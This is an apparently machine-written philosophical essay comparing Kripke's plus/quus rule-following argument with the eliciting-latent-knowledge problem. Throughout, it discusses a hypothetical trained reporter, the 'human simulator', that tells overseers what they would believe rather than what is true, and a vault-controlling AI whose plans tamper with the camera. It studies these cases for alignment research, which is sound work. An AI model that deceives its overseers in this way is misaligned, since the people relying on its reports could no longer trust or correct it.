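# Kripke's rule-following skepticism and which function a trained reporter has learned

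## Two functions a reporter could have learned, and the quus argument

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report the information it has, including information that the people asking can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. They worry that a network can get every answer right in training and still have learned to report what people would believe, when its developers wanted it to report what is true.

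Philosophers have argued about a similar worry since 1982, when the American philosopher Saul Kripke published *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. A skeptic in the book argues that no fact makes it true that someone meant addition by "plus", rather than a strange function that matches addition on every sum the person has ever done.

### Networks, weights, training and loss

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture written as numbers, into an output through many small arithmetic steps. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total after a simple adjustment. A large network has billions of weights, and together with the layout of the units they determine its output for each input.

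Developers set a network's weights by training it rather than by writing them by hand. They collect examples, each an input paired with the output they want, and choose a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. A procedure called gradient descent then finds a small change to each weight that would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process, often millions of times.

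In this plain setup, the loss depends only on the outputs on the training examples. Two networks that give the same outputs on those examples have the same loss, even if their outputs differ everywhere else.

### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

ARC's example is a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. It is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The machinery is too complicated for the owners to operate, so they leave the controls to an AI and can watch the room through a camera.

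The core of that AI is a predictor, a network trained to predict what the camera will show. Given the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts the video that would follow. The AI searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

A video can look fine even when the diamond is gone. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake, or interfere with the camera. In the Astral Codex Ten post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens. Because the ratings depend on the picture, they don't steer the search away from such plans.

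The photo must have entered into the predictor's calculations, though, since otherwise it could hardly predict that the camera will go on showing a diamond after the thief has left with it. In this sense, Christiano and colleagues write that the predictor "knows" about the tampering (the quotation marks are theirs). They propose attaching a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which shares its internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" In general, a reporter is a network, or part of one, trained to answer questions using the predictor's internal state.

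The reporter needs training examples too, and people can supply reliable answers only for scenes they understand. So the developers let a weak AI run the vault, and people can follow what it does from the video and the list of its actions. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but so crudely that everyone watching notices. The reporter trains on people's answers about these scenes, and the developers hope that it will go on answering honestly in scenes that nobody can follow. They have some reason to hope so, because the predictor already represents what is happening, and the most natural way to answer a question may be to translate that representation into human terms.

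### Direct translator and human simulator

A direct translator is a reporter that answers from the predictor's own representation of what is happening. A human simulator, which answers with what a human would believe on seeing the predicted observations, would do equally well in training.

To show how each might work internally, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, webs of variables in which the probability of each variable depends on certain others. The predictor's net might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human's has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

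The direct translator runs through the points, finds the diamond and picks the matching human value. The human simulator takes the opening video, the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and works out how a person who saw them would fill in the human web. It does not use anything else the predictor has computed about tampering.

The table gives the two reporters' answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The case that matters is the tampered scene. The diamond is gone, but the camera shows it in place, and a person could not tell from the video or the actions that it is missing.

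| Scene | Where the diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary scene, no theft | On the pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary scene, theft in plain view | Gone | No | No | Yes |
| Obvious tampering: people can tell that a photo covers the lens | Gone | No | No | Yes |
| Tampered scene | Gone | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters give the same answer on every row, so their loss is identical. Christiano and colleagues conclude that it is not obvious which one gradient descent would find. They argue only that nothing in this way of training rules out the human simulator. Even that possibility is a problem for people who plan to rely on the reporter's answers.

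On these labels, the direct translator can at best tie with the human simulator. If a tired labeler overlooks a theft and writes "yes", the direct translator answers "no" and incurs a small loss on that example, while the human simulator repeats the mistake and incurs none. The labels came from people's judgments, which is why Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator "in some sense the correct way to produce labels".

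Harder training examples would rule out some reporters that imitate human watchers, but not all of them. A trusted person could operate the vault herself, use a trick that fools the people watching, and label the scene according to what she did. A reporter that imitates those watchers would get the scene wrong. Christiano and colleagues reply that a reporter could imitate a better watcher instead. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. A reporter that simulates an ideally thorough watcher, who checks for all hundred, will detect the trick and fit the enlarged training set. It will still answer wrongly when an AI exploits some fact about transistors that no human understands. The new examples enlarge the set of scenes on which the two kinds of reporter agree, but the two still differ outside that set.

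Researchers still describe the problem in much the same terms. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restate it for any fact hidden from the people asking the questions. They too say that the natural way for training to go wrong is for the reporter to learn to give answers that humans would judge true.

### Kripke's skeptic

In Kripke's example, a woman has done many sums, all with numbers below 57. The figure is arbitrary, but some such limit exists for everyone because everyone has done only finitely many sums. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she works it out and answers 125.

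The skeptic tells her that she should have said 5. In the past, he suggests, she used "plus" for a function called quus, which Kripke defines like this:

> x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
>
> x quus y = 5, otherwise

A function in this sense is anything that pairs each input with one output, and quus is as well defined as addition. A function's extension is the full list of its inputs with their outputs. Addition and quus have different extensions, but they give the same output for every pair of numbers the woman has worked with, so each answer she has given was right for both. For example, 20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50. The skeptic asks what entitles her to answer 125 if she wants to go on using the word as she always has.

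The skeptic is asking which function her word stood for, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains. He accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, whatever anybody means by anything. He also grants that she remembers everything she has done and has before her every fact about her own mind and behavior that might bear on the matter. If she still cannot point to the fact that made her mean addition, the reason can't be that she missed it. Most commentators therefore take the challenge to concern what facts there are, not what anyone can know, although Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) records that the philosopher Hannah Ginsborg disagrees.

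The skeptic starts by asking what the speaker meant in the past, because the two of them could not hold the conversation if their words meant nothing now. But once he has shown that nothing made her mean addition yesterday, the same reasoning will apply to today.

The teaching slides *Kripkenstein* present the argument as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that if a speaker meant plus and not quus, some fact about her must determine that she did. The second is that there is no such fact. The conclusion is that she did not mean plus. The slides defend the first premise on the grounds that people could have used the "+" sign for quus, so something must distinguish those who do from those who don't. Most of Kripke's chapter defends the second.

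He puts two conditions on any fact the woman might offer. First, it must establish that she meant addition and not quus, for every pair of numbers, including pairs she will never meet. Second, it must show why 125 is the justified response to 68 + 57. A fact that only let someone predict her answer would leave open whether the answer was correct by the standard she had set herself. Philosophers disagree about how much this second condition demands. On one reading, what a person means obliges her to use the word in certain ways. On a more modest reading, it is enough that her answer is not an unjustified guess.

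The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts ten kinds of fact that Kripke considers and rejects. The speaker's past answers fit both addition and quus. She may say that she was following an instruction: count out 68 marbles, count out 57 more, push the heaps together and count them all. The skeptic then asks how she knows that by "count" she didn't mean "quount", a procedure that differs from counting on large heaps just as quus differs from addition on large numbers. She might point to laws of arithmetic that hold only if "+" stands for addition, to a mental image, or to her disposition to give the sum when asked. Kripke chiefly objects that the disposition describes what she would answer, not what she ought to answer; he also objects that her dispositions are finite and include her mistakes. She might say that she works like a calculator built to add, or that addition is the simplest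 hypothesis about her. The remaining candidates are further from anything an observer could record: a distinctive inner experience of meaning plus, a grasp of an abstract object that is the sense of the word, and a basic mental state of meaning addition that consists in nothing else. Kripke concedes that an appeal to the basic state may be irrefutable, but he calls the appeal desperate and the state mysterious. He finds the skeptic's conclusion intolerable and ends by locating meaning in the agreement of a community of speakers.

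### From the sum to the vault

The reporter's training answers correspond to the woman's past sums, and the tampered scene corresponds to 68 + 57. "Report what is true" corresponds to addition, and "report what a human would believe" to quus. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) draw the same parallel for language models, with finite training data corresponding to finite past use. They conclude that success on any fixed set of test cases does not establish that a model has acquired the rule for further cases.

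The reporter's case is more pressing in one respect, because the human simulator is a serious candidate for the function it learned, whereas Kripke grants that the quus hypothesis is wild and that nobody could propose it sincerely. The labeling process may even favor the human simulator.

Developers also have better access to a network than anyone has to the woman's mind. They can copy the network, run it on scenes that never came up in training, and inspect every weight, whereas nobody can examine her brain and find what she would answer to every sum. This access makes the reporter's case look easier, but it doesn't by itself answer the skeptic. He had already granted every fact about the woman's mind and behavior, and he claimed that none of them settled which function she meant. The developers would still have to say which fact about the network meets Kripke's conditions. The quus argument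 may show that no fact does, in which case nothing makes a trained reporter a direct translator rather than a human simulator.

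## What the quus argument shows about a reporter

Kripke's argument carries over to a reporter almost line by line:

1. In training, the reporter answered finitely many questions, all about scenes that people could judge correctly.
2. In those scenes the truth coincides with what people believe, so every training answer fits both "report what is true" and "report what a human would believe".
3. If the reporter follows one rule and not the other, some fact about it makes this so.
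4. Such a fact would have to settle the right answer for every scene, tampered scenes included, and show why the reporter ought to give that answer.
5. No fact about the reporter does this.
6. So there is no fact about which of the two rules the reporter follows.

Lines 1 and 2 describe the vault example, and most of the dispute is over line 5. In *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), the philosopher Paul Boghossian points out that Kripke argues for his version of line 5 by elimination. Boghossian considers the elimination of past use and inner experience indisputable, and that of dispositions controversial. An argument by elimination depends on listing every candidate, and the candidates change when the speaker is a network. Nobody suggests that a reporter has a special feeling of meaning "true", and line 2 rules out its training record. Three candidates remain, each with defenders: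 the answers the reporter would give in scenes it never encountered, its weights, and the simplicity of one rule compared with the other.

A developer might try to add a fact by putting an instruction before every question, such as "answer according to what is in the vault, not how it looks". The instruction needs interpreting, just as "count" did in Kripke's example. If the network learns what the instruction means only from the training labels, the loss is the same whether it ties those words to the truth or to what people believe.

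### Evidence, extension and standard

The question "Which function has the reporter learned?" can mean at least three things. The evidence question is what an observer can infer from the training answers. The extension question is what the reporter would answer about every scene, including scenes nobody will ever show it. The standard question is what makes any of those answers correct or mistaken.

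The evidence question doesn't depend on Kripke's argument. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) gives the simple example of a network that tells cats from dogs. If all the cats in its pictures have pointy ears and slitted pupils, and all the dogs have floppy ears and round pupils, the network's success fits a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally well, so it can't show which one the network relies on. A picture of a cat in dim light, with pointy ears and round pupils, would help. The vault's developers have no equivalent picture, because a tampered scene is by definition one that they can't label from what they see. So training answers alone don't identify the rule, and Friedl and colleagues have proved a general result of this kind for training that depends only on behavior.

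Kripke's skeptic grants every fact about the speaker and argues that none of them settles whether the speaker meant plus or quus. The ELK problem starts from the training behavior alone. If the training answers don't settle which function the reporter learned, the developers may not have looked at enough evidence, so it would be a mistake to conclude that nothing could settle it.

On the extension question, a network seems to be in a better position than a person. Its weights determine an output even for inputs that nobody tries, while Kripke considers a person's dispositions too limited to cover every sum. But suppose the developers somehow had a complete list of the reporter's answers, and it matched the truth except in a few thousand scenes with heavy glare, where the reporter outputs "no" although the diamond is plainly visible in its place. They could describe the reporter as a direct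 translator that makes mistakes in glare, or as a flawless computation of an odd function, truth-except-in-glare. Both descriptions fit the whole list, so the developers can't use it to choose between them.

Kripke's argument has most force on the question of which standard the reporter's output should meet. A fact about what the reporter will output doesn't settle what it ought to output. Boghossian explains the difference with the word "green". If "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things and nothing else, however people are inclined to use it. Likewise, "yes" in the tampered scene is a mistake if the reporter's rule is to report what is true, but correct if its rule is to report what a human would believe.

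According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some stronger readings of Kripke's second condition require that the state of meaning addition guide the speaker and that she be able to cite it in her defense. The philosopher Crispin Wright wants an explanation of how people know so effortlessly what they mean. The owners of a vault need none of this from a reporter. But the encyclopedia notes that the skeptic's question arises even if we require only that something set a standard of correctness.

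For their main purpose, the developers don't seem to need the reporter to have a standard of its own, because they supply one. They want to know whether the network will print "yes" when the diamond is gone, which is the extension question with the human meanings of "diamond" and "gone" taken for granted. There can be a definite fact about whether the reporter will print "yes" when the pedestal is empty, even if nothing inside it makes that answer a mistake by its own rule. The quus argument therefore doesn't show that it is indeterminate whether a reporter will mislead people. It could show this only if it also undermined the human meanings, or if the network's outputs turned out not to be determinate.

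### Hybrid reporters

The human simulator is not a very close match for quus. It does the same kind of thing in every scene, and it is an ordinary enough function that somebody might build it on purpose. Quus is addition up to a bound and something else past it. A reporter of that shape would look like this:

> size hybrid = what is true, if the scene has fewer than N objects
>
> size hybrid = what a human would believe, otherwise

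If every training scene has fewer than N objects, the size hybrid fits all the training answers, and so does every version with a bound larger than N. The skeptic can likewise replace the 57 in quus with any larger number.

Christiano and colleagues found less artificial hybrids while looking for ways to penalize the human simulator. One answers "yes" if the diamond is there or if the human will believe it is there. Another has memorized a description of its own predictor. It behaves as a human simulator when attached to that predictor and outputs nonsense when attached to any other, which defeats a penalty on reporters that work with many different predictors.

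The table compares four reporters on the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" In the staged theft, the diamond is safe, but the video convinces people that it is gone.

| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator | Size hybrid | Either-or hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any scene that people judge correctly | True answer | True answer | True answer | True answer |
| Tampered scene, fewer than N objects | No | Yes | No | Yes |
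| Tampered scene, N objects or more | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staged theft, fewer than N objects | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A developer who stages the tampering herself can rule out some of these. If the reporter outputs "no" in a small scene she has tampered with, it isn't a simulator of the watchers she fooled, and it isn't the either-or hybrid. To rule out the size hybrid, she needs a tampered scene with at least N objects, and she doesn't know N. The larger the scene, the harder it is for her to be sure of the correct answer.

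Training can produce functions of this shape. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) describes networks that learn procedures such as reversing a sequence or adding binary numbers. When their experience of addition went up to only ten symbols, training produced what the paper calls a quus, a function that matched addition on the sums the network had seen but deviated from it on longer ones, especially in the higher digits. Experience of up to twenty symbols almost eliminated the deviation, and the resulting rule could add numbers a hundred binary digits long. This is encouraging for arithmetic, where reliable answers are available for longer sums. The same remedy for the size hybrid would require larger scenes in which people are fooled but the label is still right.

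### Whether one can be skeptical about networks only

The quus argument can't support the pessimistic conclusion that no reporter is ever really a direct translator and that people should assume the worst. If nothing makes a network a direct translator, nothing makes it a human simulator either.

The pessimist has a worse problem, because the idea of a human simulator relies on people's beliefs, and beliefs have content just as words have meaning. Boghossian argues that a skeptic who rejects one must reject the other, whether words get their meaning from thoughts or thoughts get their content from words. Suppose a labeler watches the tampered video and believes that there is a diamond on the pedestal. The skeptic can ask why her belief isn't about a "quiamond", which is a diamond in any scene she has judged so far and a glass copy in any other. If the skeptic's argument works, no fact about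 her settles the question, and "what a human would believe" no longer picks out one answer per scene.

The skeptic's argument also applies to the predictor. Colin McGinn doubted that it could extend from words to concepts. Boghossian replies that if people think in some inner code, its symbols also have conditions of correct use, so the skeptic can ask what fixes those. Further thoughts can't fix them, because they would raise the same question. The occasions on which the symbol occurred can't either, and if Kripke is right, neither can dispositions. The skeptic will likewise deny that anything makes one of the predictor's internal variables stand for the diamond's location. If that is right, the direct translator has nothing definite to translate.

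Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, comes closest to skepticism about networks alone. He argues that when people talk with a language model, only the people enforce correctness, only they are accountable, and an output counts for something only through what they do with it. He takes from Kripke the point that no fact about an isolated system settles which continuation is correct. He thinks more capable models wouldn't change this, because being answerable to others is a position within a practice of mutual criticism, which no test of behavior can establish. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

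But if Kripke is right, no fact about an isolated person settles the correct continuation either. In Fenoglio's account, people differ from models because they belong to a practice, an idea he takes from Wittgenstein and the American philosopher Robert Brandom. The quus argument doesn't establish this difference, so someone who is skeptical only about networks needs an extra premise about what people have and networks lack.

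Even then, the vault's owners have the same problem. They mean something by "diamond", so the answer "yes" is false by their standard when the pedestal is empty. But they would accept that answer in the tampered scene, because nobody there is in a position to object. ELK is about exactly these scenes, where an answer can be wrong by human standards without any human correcting it.

### What ARC takes for granted

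Christiano and colleagues assume that people's questions are about diamonds and that a model can know something it doesn't report. They have no formal definition of "knowledge" and don't expect one until somebody has solved the problem. Until then, they write, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They test proposals with a game in which a builder suggests a way of training and a breaker constructs a case where it fails. Human judgment has been enough in practice because the breaker has so far always found a case so clear that nobody would argue over whether the model knew better.

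To win, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues list seven signs that together strongly suggest such knowledge, without claiming that knowledge requires them. For a model that answers "yes" when the diamond is gone, they come to this:

- The question is unambiguously about something in the world, the diamond's whereabouts, both in this scene and in the relevant training scenes.
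- The two candidate answers are very different.
- The diamond's whereabouts have observable effects, which people roughly understand.
- The model can predict how people use the relevant words, even about hypothetical cases, and it would answer correctly where people could tell and where doing so lowered its loss.
- The whereabouts matter to the model's original task, so that the best prediction depends on them.
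- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the whereabouts, and this tracking is part of what makes its loss low.
- In this very scene, that feature gives the model a much lower loss than it would have if the diamond were really there.

The last three signs concern correlations, causes and what would have happened otherwise. The skeptic can accept them all and still ask why a feature that has tracked the diamond's location should stand for that location, rather than for something else that has coincided with it so far. The first and fourth signs presuppose that people's words have settled meanings. The list is a working test for people who already share a language, so it would be unfair to fault it for not refuting Kripke.

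Still, ARC does commit itself on the standard question, most visibly in a borderline case. Imagine people who think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI whose model of the world contains viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern of illness to which people apply the word. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, people might again infer miasma, but the reporter should not agree. A human simulator would say "miasma" in both cases. Christiano and colleagues would not accept a case like this as a decisive counterexample, and they regard what the reporter should say there as a matter for philosophy. But the verdict they favor makes the correct use of a word depend on what causes the pattern, even where everyone who uses the word would get it wrong.

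### Agreement with a community

Kripke's own response, called the skeptical solution, accepts that there are no such facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies his target as "classical realism", the view that facts about what a speaker meant determine which later uses are correct. Kripke concedes that the skeptic refutes this view and asks instead when people may say that someone means addition.

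On Kripke's account, other speakers may say that Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones. Jones may make mistakes, but they should look like slips in a procedure the others share, and they should not often be as bizarre as answering 5 for 68 + 57. Talking about what people mean is useful because it helps distinguish those who will keep following the shared procedure from those who won't. Someone buying five apples, for example, wants to know which grocers will keep counting as she does and which have quus-like habits.

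Both reporters pass this test wherever people can check. They agree with the community in every training scene, simple or not, so people are entitled to say that either one reports whether the diamond is there. In a tampered scene, the human simulator does better on the test because it says "yes" along with everybody watching. The direct translator says "no" while the screen shows a diamond, which must look to those people about as bizarre as answering "5" to 68 + 57.

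The community isn't confined to the video. Somebody could open the vault, and then everyone would side with the direct translator. But opening the vault turns the scene into one that people can check, and ARC's worry is about scenes that nobody checks, or where people find out too late.

Barman and colleagues add two limits to what shared practice can do for a trained model. First, other people keep correcting a speaker, whereas a model under test is checked against judgments already made about a fixed set of cases. Second, even if a practice determines which answers are correct, it doesn't show what capacity produced them. Permission to call a reporter honest would reflect its performance so far, but the owners want to know whether it will report the next scene honestly.

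A community may also be unable to set an objective standard. Wright (1984) holds that it "ultimately fares no better" than a lone speaker if meaning is meant to be objective. A community, too, has used its words only a finite number of times. All the labelers together have said "the diamond is there" only about certain scenes, and those uses fit "there is a diamond" and "careful observers would think that there is a diamond" equally well. Agreement among more people doesn't distinguish these two meanings if they agree only about familiar kinds of scenes.

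### Whether the denial of meaning facts is coherent

Boghossian and the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi object, more basically, that nobody can coherently deny that there are facts about meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this objection for two kinds of denial.

An error theorist says that every statement of the form "Jones means addition" is false, but that people should keep making such statements because they are useful. The statements are useful only if people follow some norm in making them, such as Kripke's norm of agreement with the community. But the error theorist also says that nobody follows a norm.

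A non-factualist says that "Jones means addition" does something other than state a fact. But there must still be right and wrong occasions for saying it, and the skeptic can ask what determines them. In the encyclopedia's example, a composer named Glenn says "Let's write a fugue!" The sentence might be correct if he plans to write a fugue, or it might be correct if he plans to write a fugue before a certain date or a novel after it. Something must make one condition rather than the other govern his words, and that would be a fact about meaning.

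Allan Gibbard, an American philosopher who defends a view of this type, rejects the charge. He replies that a claim about what meaning consists in may itself express a plan, as some philosophers think claims about goodness express attitudes. A skeptic can add that his critics are judging him by notions like "correct" and "norm", which he proposes to replace. But he then has to supply the replacements, and it is hard to see how he could explain them without relying on what his own words mean.

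Developers who tried to be skeptics about their reporter would face the same difficulty. Suppose they say there is no fact about whether it is honest, but they will call it honest whenever it passes a certain audit. The audit is a rule, so if no facts settle which rule anyone follows, none settles whether the auditors applied theirs or a quus-like variant that passes every reporter after the thousandth. So the charge of incoherence, if it is sound, shows that there are some facts about meaning, presumably about people at least. It doesn't show what those facts consist in or whether there are any about networks.

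The philosopher George Wilson takes a middle position. He accepts that there are no facts of the kind the skeptic was looking for, but not that nobody means anything. He suggests that what people mean by a word gets settled over time. That might suit "miasma", since later generations had to decide what to do with the word. It suits the diamond less well, because if a thief has taken it, the answer "yes" is already wrong tonight, whatever anyone says later.

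### Irreducible meaning facts

The remaining possibility is that meaning addition by "plus" is a fact in its own right, which nobody can explain in terms of behavior, brain states or anything else that doesn't already involve meaning. Kripke calls such a state mysterious. He also objects that it would have to be a finite state of a finite mind, and he doesn't see how a finite state could rule out a quus-like interpretation.

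McGinn replies that Kripke assumed that talk of meaning must reduce to something else. Boghossian thinks Kripke needed to argue that irreducible meaning facts would be too strange to exist, but didn't. At the end of his survey, Boghossian favors the view that facts about meaning are real, irreducible and independent of anyone's judgment, although he finds this plausible for the contents of thoughts and not for the meanings of words.

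How much this would help with a reporter depends on the version. Boghossian has argued in later work that if meanings are determinate, the non-semantic facts can't fix them. Two beings could then be physically identical and differ in what they mean. If that held for networks, two reporters with the same weights and the same outputs could follow different rules, and no inspection would reveal the difference. The developers could accept this, because both networks would print the same word in the tampered scene and the difference would never cause the loss of a diamond.

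Alexander Miller, who also defends irreducible facts, ties them more closely to human life. On his account, Jones's intention to add is basic, but Jones has it partly because he is human, and general facts about human nature almost guarantee that training in arithmetic has its usual result. We can't assume that training a network on labels will have the intended result, and the ELK problem is about whether it does.

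If irreducible content belongs only to thoughts, a reporter has such content only if it thinks. Otherwise its "yes" presumably gets its meaning from the people who use the word. Their usage then sets the standard for a correct answer, and by that standard "yes" is wrong if the diamond is gone. This gives the developers a reason to call the human simulator's answer false, but they can't infer from it whether the network they have trained will give that answer.

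## Whether dispositions settle what the reporter reports

The woman in Kripke's example had never worked out 68 + 57, but it was already true that she would answer 125 if anyone asked. A disposition is what a system would do in given circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, because it would break if somebody did. So an obvious reply to the skeptic is that the woman meant addition because she was disposed to give sums, including sums nobody had yet asked her for.

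The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view reductive dispositionalism. In its simple version, to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to answer with the sum, and to mean cat by "cat" is to be disposed to apply the word to cats. Its defenders want to explain meaning in terms of something else, so they must describe the dispositions without relying on notions like meaning, intention or correctness.

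In the vault example, on the dispositional view, a reporter reports what is true if it is disposed to give the true answer about every scene, and what a human would believe if it is disposed to give that answer instead. The direct translator and the human simulator differ in their dispositions even if nobody ever shows them a tampered scene.

Barman and colleagues consider the dispositional reply for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They grant that what a transformer learns applies to new inputs, as a disposition does, but ask how anyone would know that it had a plus disposition rather than a quus disposition. Kripke's own objections go beyond this question about evidence, because he argues that even a complete account of someone's dispositions wouldn't settle what she means.

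### Numbers too large to add

Kripke objects that a person's dispositions are finite, just as her past sums are. Some numbers, which Boghossian calls inaccessible, have so many digits that she would die before anyone finished reading them out. The skeptic can redefine quus so that it equals addition for every pair of numbers she can add and gives 5 for all other pairs. She isn't disposed to give any answer for those other pairs, so her dispositions fit both functions.

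The British philosopher Simon Blackburn replied in 1984 that ordinary dispositions are infinite in a harmless way. A glass could break at infinitely many places and times. It would decay before reaching Alpha Centauri, but we can still say that it would break if struck there. Blackburn suggests that, similarly, the woman's answer for two inaccessible numbers is the one she would reach by repeating the procedures she is disposed to use.

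Boghossian rejected the comparison between the glass and the woman in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?* (2015). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument, we can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing the glass, but to imagine the woman adding inaccessible numbers, we may have to give her a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say that she therefore has the potential to become world champion. The encyclopedia adds that Blackburn can't appeal to the "procedures" she uses, because using a procedure is already following a rule. Kripke had a related worry that some ways of enlarging her brain might leave her computing something other than sums, and that it would beg the question to allow only those that keep her adding.

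Other philosophers look for dispositions the woman already has. Jared Warren (2020) breaks a huge sum into steps. She would die before she finished all the columns, but for any one column she is disposed to add the two digits and whatever she has carried. Warren counts this collection of small dispositions as a "composite" disposition to give the whole sum. In *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, Guardo (2021) finds this promising as an answer to the finitude problem, but he denies that a composite disposition is really a disposition. He compares having one to buying the bricks for a house rather than the house itself.

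Jackman, in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, points to dispositions that apply to numbers of any size. If someone asks him to add 1 to a number ending in 7, he will change the 7 to an 8 without needing to read the digits in front of it. If he sees two inaccessible numbers, one above the other, with 5 written as their sum, he will conclude that somebody has made an error. These dispositions rule out Kripke's redefined quus. Jackman admits that they don't rule out every rival, such as a function whose value for inaccessible numbers is one digit off the true sum.

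The finitude problem mostly disappears for a tampered scene, because the scene isn't too large for the reporter. It is a video and a list of actions, in the same format as the training data. If the developers had such a scene, they could run the predictor and the reporter on it today without changing any weights. So a tampered scene is more like an unfamiliar room in which someone might drop Blackburn's glass than like a number that would require a larger brain. The reporter has a definite disposition for that scene, or a definite probability of printing "yes" if its output is partly random.

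The reporter does have an equivalent of the inaccessible numbers. Suppose a size hybrid reports the truth about scenes of up to N objects, where N is larger than any scene the reporter's input can encode. The reporter's dispositions fit this hybrid and a direct translator equally well. But the difference between the two will never cause the owners to lose a diamond, because the reporter can't receive a scene with more than N objects.

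### A thousand labels and twenty mistakes

People are disposed to make mistakes, and Kripke argues that a dispositionalist can't count these as mistakes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Smith always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong. But if her dispositions fix what she means, she means a different function, addition without carrying, and 28 is the correct answer.

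Suppose people label 1,000 scenes to train a reporter and get 20 of them wrong, because somebody has swapped the diamond for a good glass replica and the labelers believe the diamond is still there. The trained reporter matches all 1,000 labels. It has made no errors if its rule is to report what a human would believe, and 20 if its rule is to report what is true. The table adds a perverse third rule for comparison.

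| Rule that the reporter supposedly follows | 980 scenes with correct labels | 20 scenes with wrong labels | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report what a human would believe | All correct | All correct | 0% |
| Report what is true | All correct | All mistaken | 2% |
| Report the opposite of what is true | All mistaken | All correct | 98% |

The reporter's outputs are the same in every row. So it is either a truth reporter with a 2% error rate or a belief reporter that makes no errors, and its dispositions in these scenes don't determine which.

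If we choose the rule with the fewest errors, the best rule for any reporter is "output whatever this reporter outputs", and nothing the reporter does could count as an error. But if errors don't count against a rule at all, the reporter could be following any rule. Jackman makes this point with "fuss", a function that gives zero for every pair of numbers. A skeptic who may assume as many errors as he likes can say that people have always meant fuss by "plus" and have miscalculated almost every time.

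The developers could also test the reporter on new scenes with new replicas. If it is right about these, it has probably memorized 20 exceptions. If it is wrong, it has learned something more general, which it could do only if the labelers' mistakes follow a pattern that a network can learn. The test is useful because the two reporters would behave very differently in use, but it doesn't settle which outputs are errors. A reporter that outputs "yes" for every good replica could be predicting people's beliefs, or it could be reporting on diamonds and be bad at telling them from glass.

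What a reporter would output after retraining isn't one of its present dispositions, because retraining changes its weights. So the developers can't show that the 20 outputs are errors by arguing that the reporter would stop giving them if it were retrained on corrected labels. Guardo describes a diamond cup that would break if struck after someone had rearranged its structure into that of ordinary glass, which doesn't make the cup fragile now.

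The skeptic's challenge also applies to the 980 scenes with correct labels. Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, argues that philosophers have been wrong to treat the puzzle as one about new cases only. Even if the woman had already answered 125 to 68 + 57 many times, the skeptic could still ask whether those answers matched what she meant. Likewise, a labeled scene shows what the reporter outputs there, but not which rule makes that output correct. Developers who only want to predict the reporter will still find familiar scenes easier than new ones, because they have already seen what it does there.

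### What normal conditions would be for a network

Warren's answer to the error problem is to count only some dispositions. On his account, someone means addition by "+" if her disposition to give the sum meets three conditions:

- It is general, which means that she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of the situations that count.
- It is stable, so that the proportion of other answers falls toward zero as she checks again and again.
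- It holds in normal situations, where nothing inside or outside her is interfering with her thinking. She isn't drunk or exhausted, for example, and there are no mind-bending chemicals in the air.

If someone forgets to carry a 1 in the seventeenth step of a long sum, Warren can call this a mistake because that person has a general and stable disposition to carry it in normal situations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the account is either incomplete or circular. Suppose the woman is sober, rested and reliably disposed to give sums. She might mean addition and be answering correctly, or mean some other function and be answering incorrectly. There are infinitely many such functions, and "normal" has to exclude all of them. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that any description could do this without including the condition that she means addition, which is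 what Warren set out to explain.

Guardo raises a different objection, which he calls the Privilege Argument. The woman is disposed to give certain answers when sober and others when drunk, and she has both dispositions now, so he asks why the sober ones should fix what she means. The dispositionalist can't reply that the sober dispositions give the correct answers, because what counts as correct depends on what she means. Guardo thinks Warren has shown at most that if the sober dispositions matter, people mean roughly what everyone supposes. He thinks it is reasonable to ask a reductive theory to justify privileging them. Neuroscientists who identify memories with states of the neocortex can point to patients with brain lesions and to scans to explain why they chose that part of the brain, and he wants something comparable from the dispositionalist.

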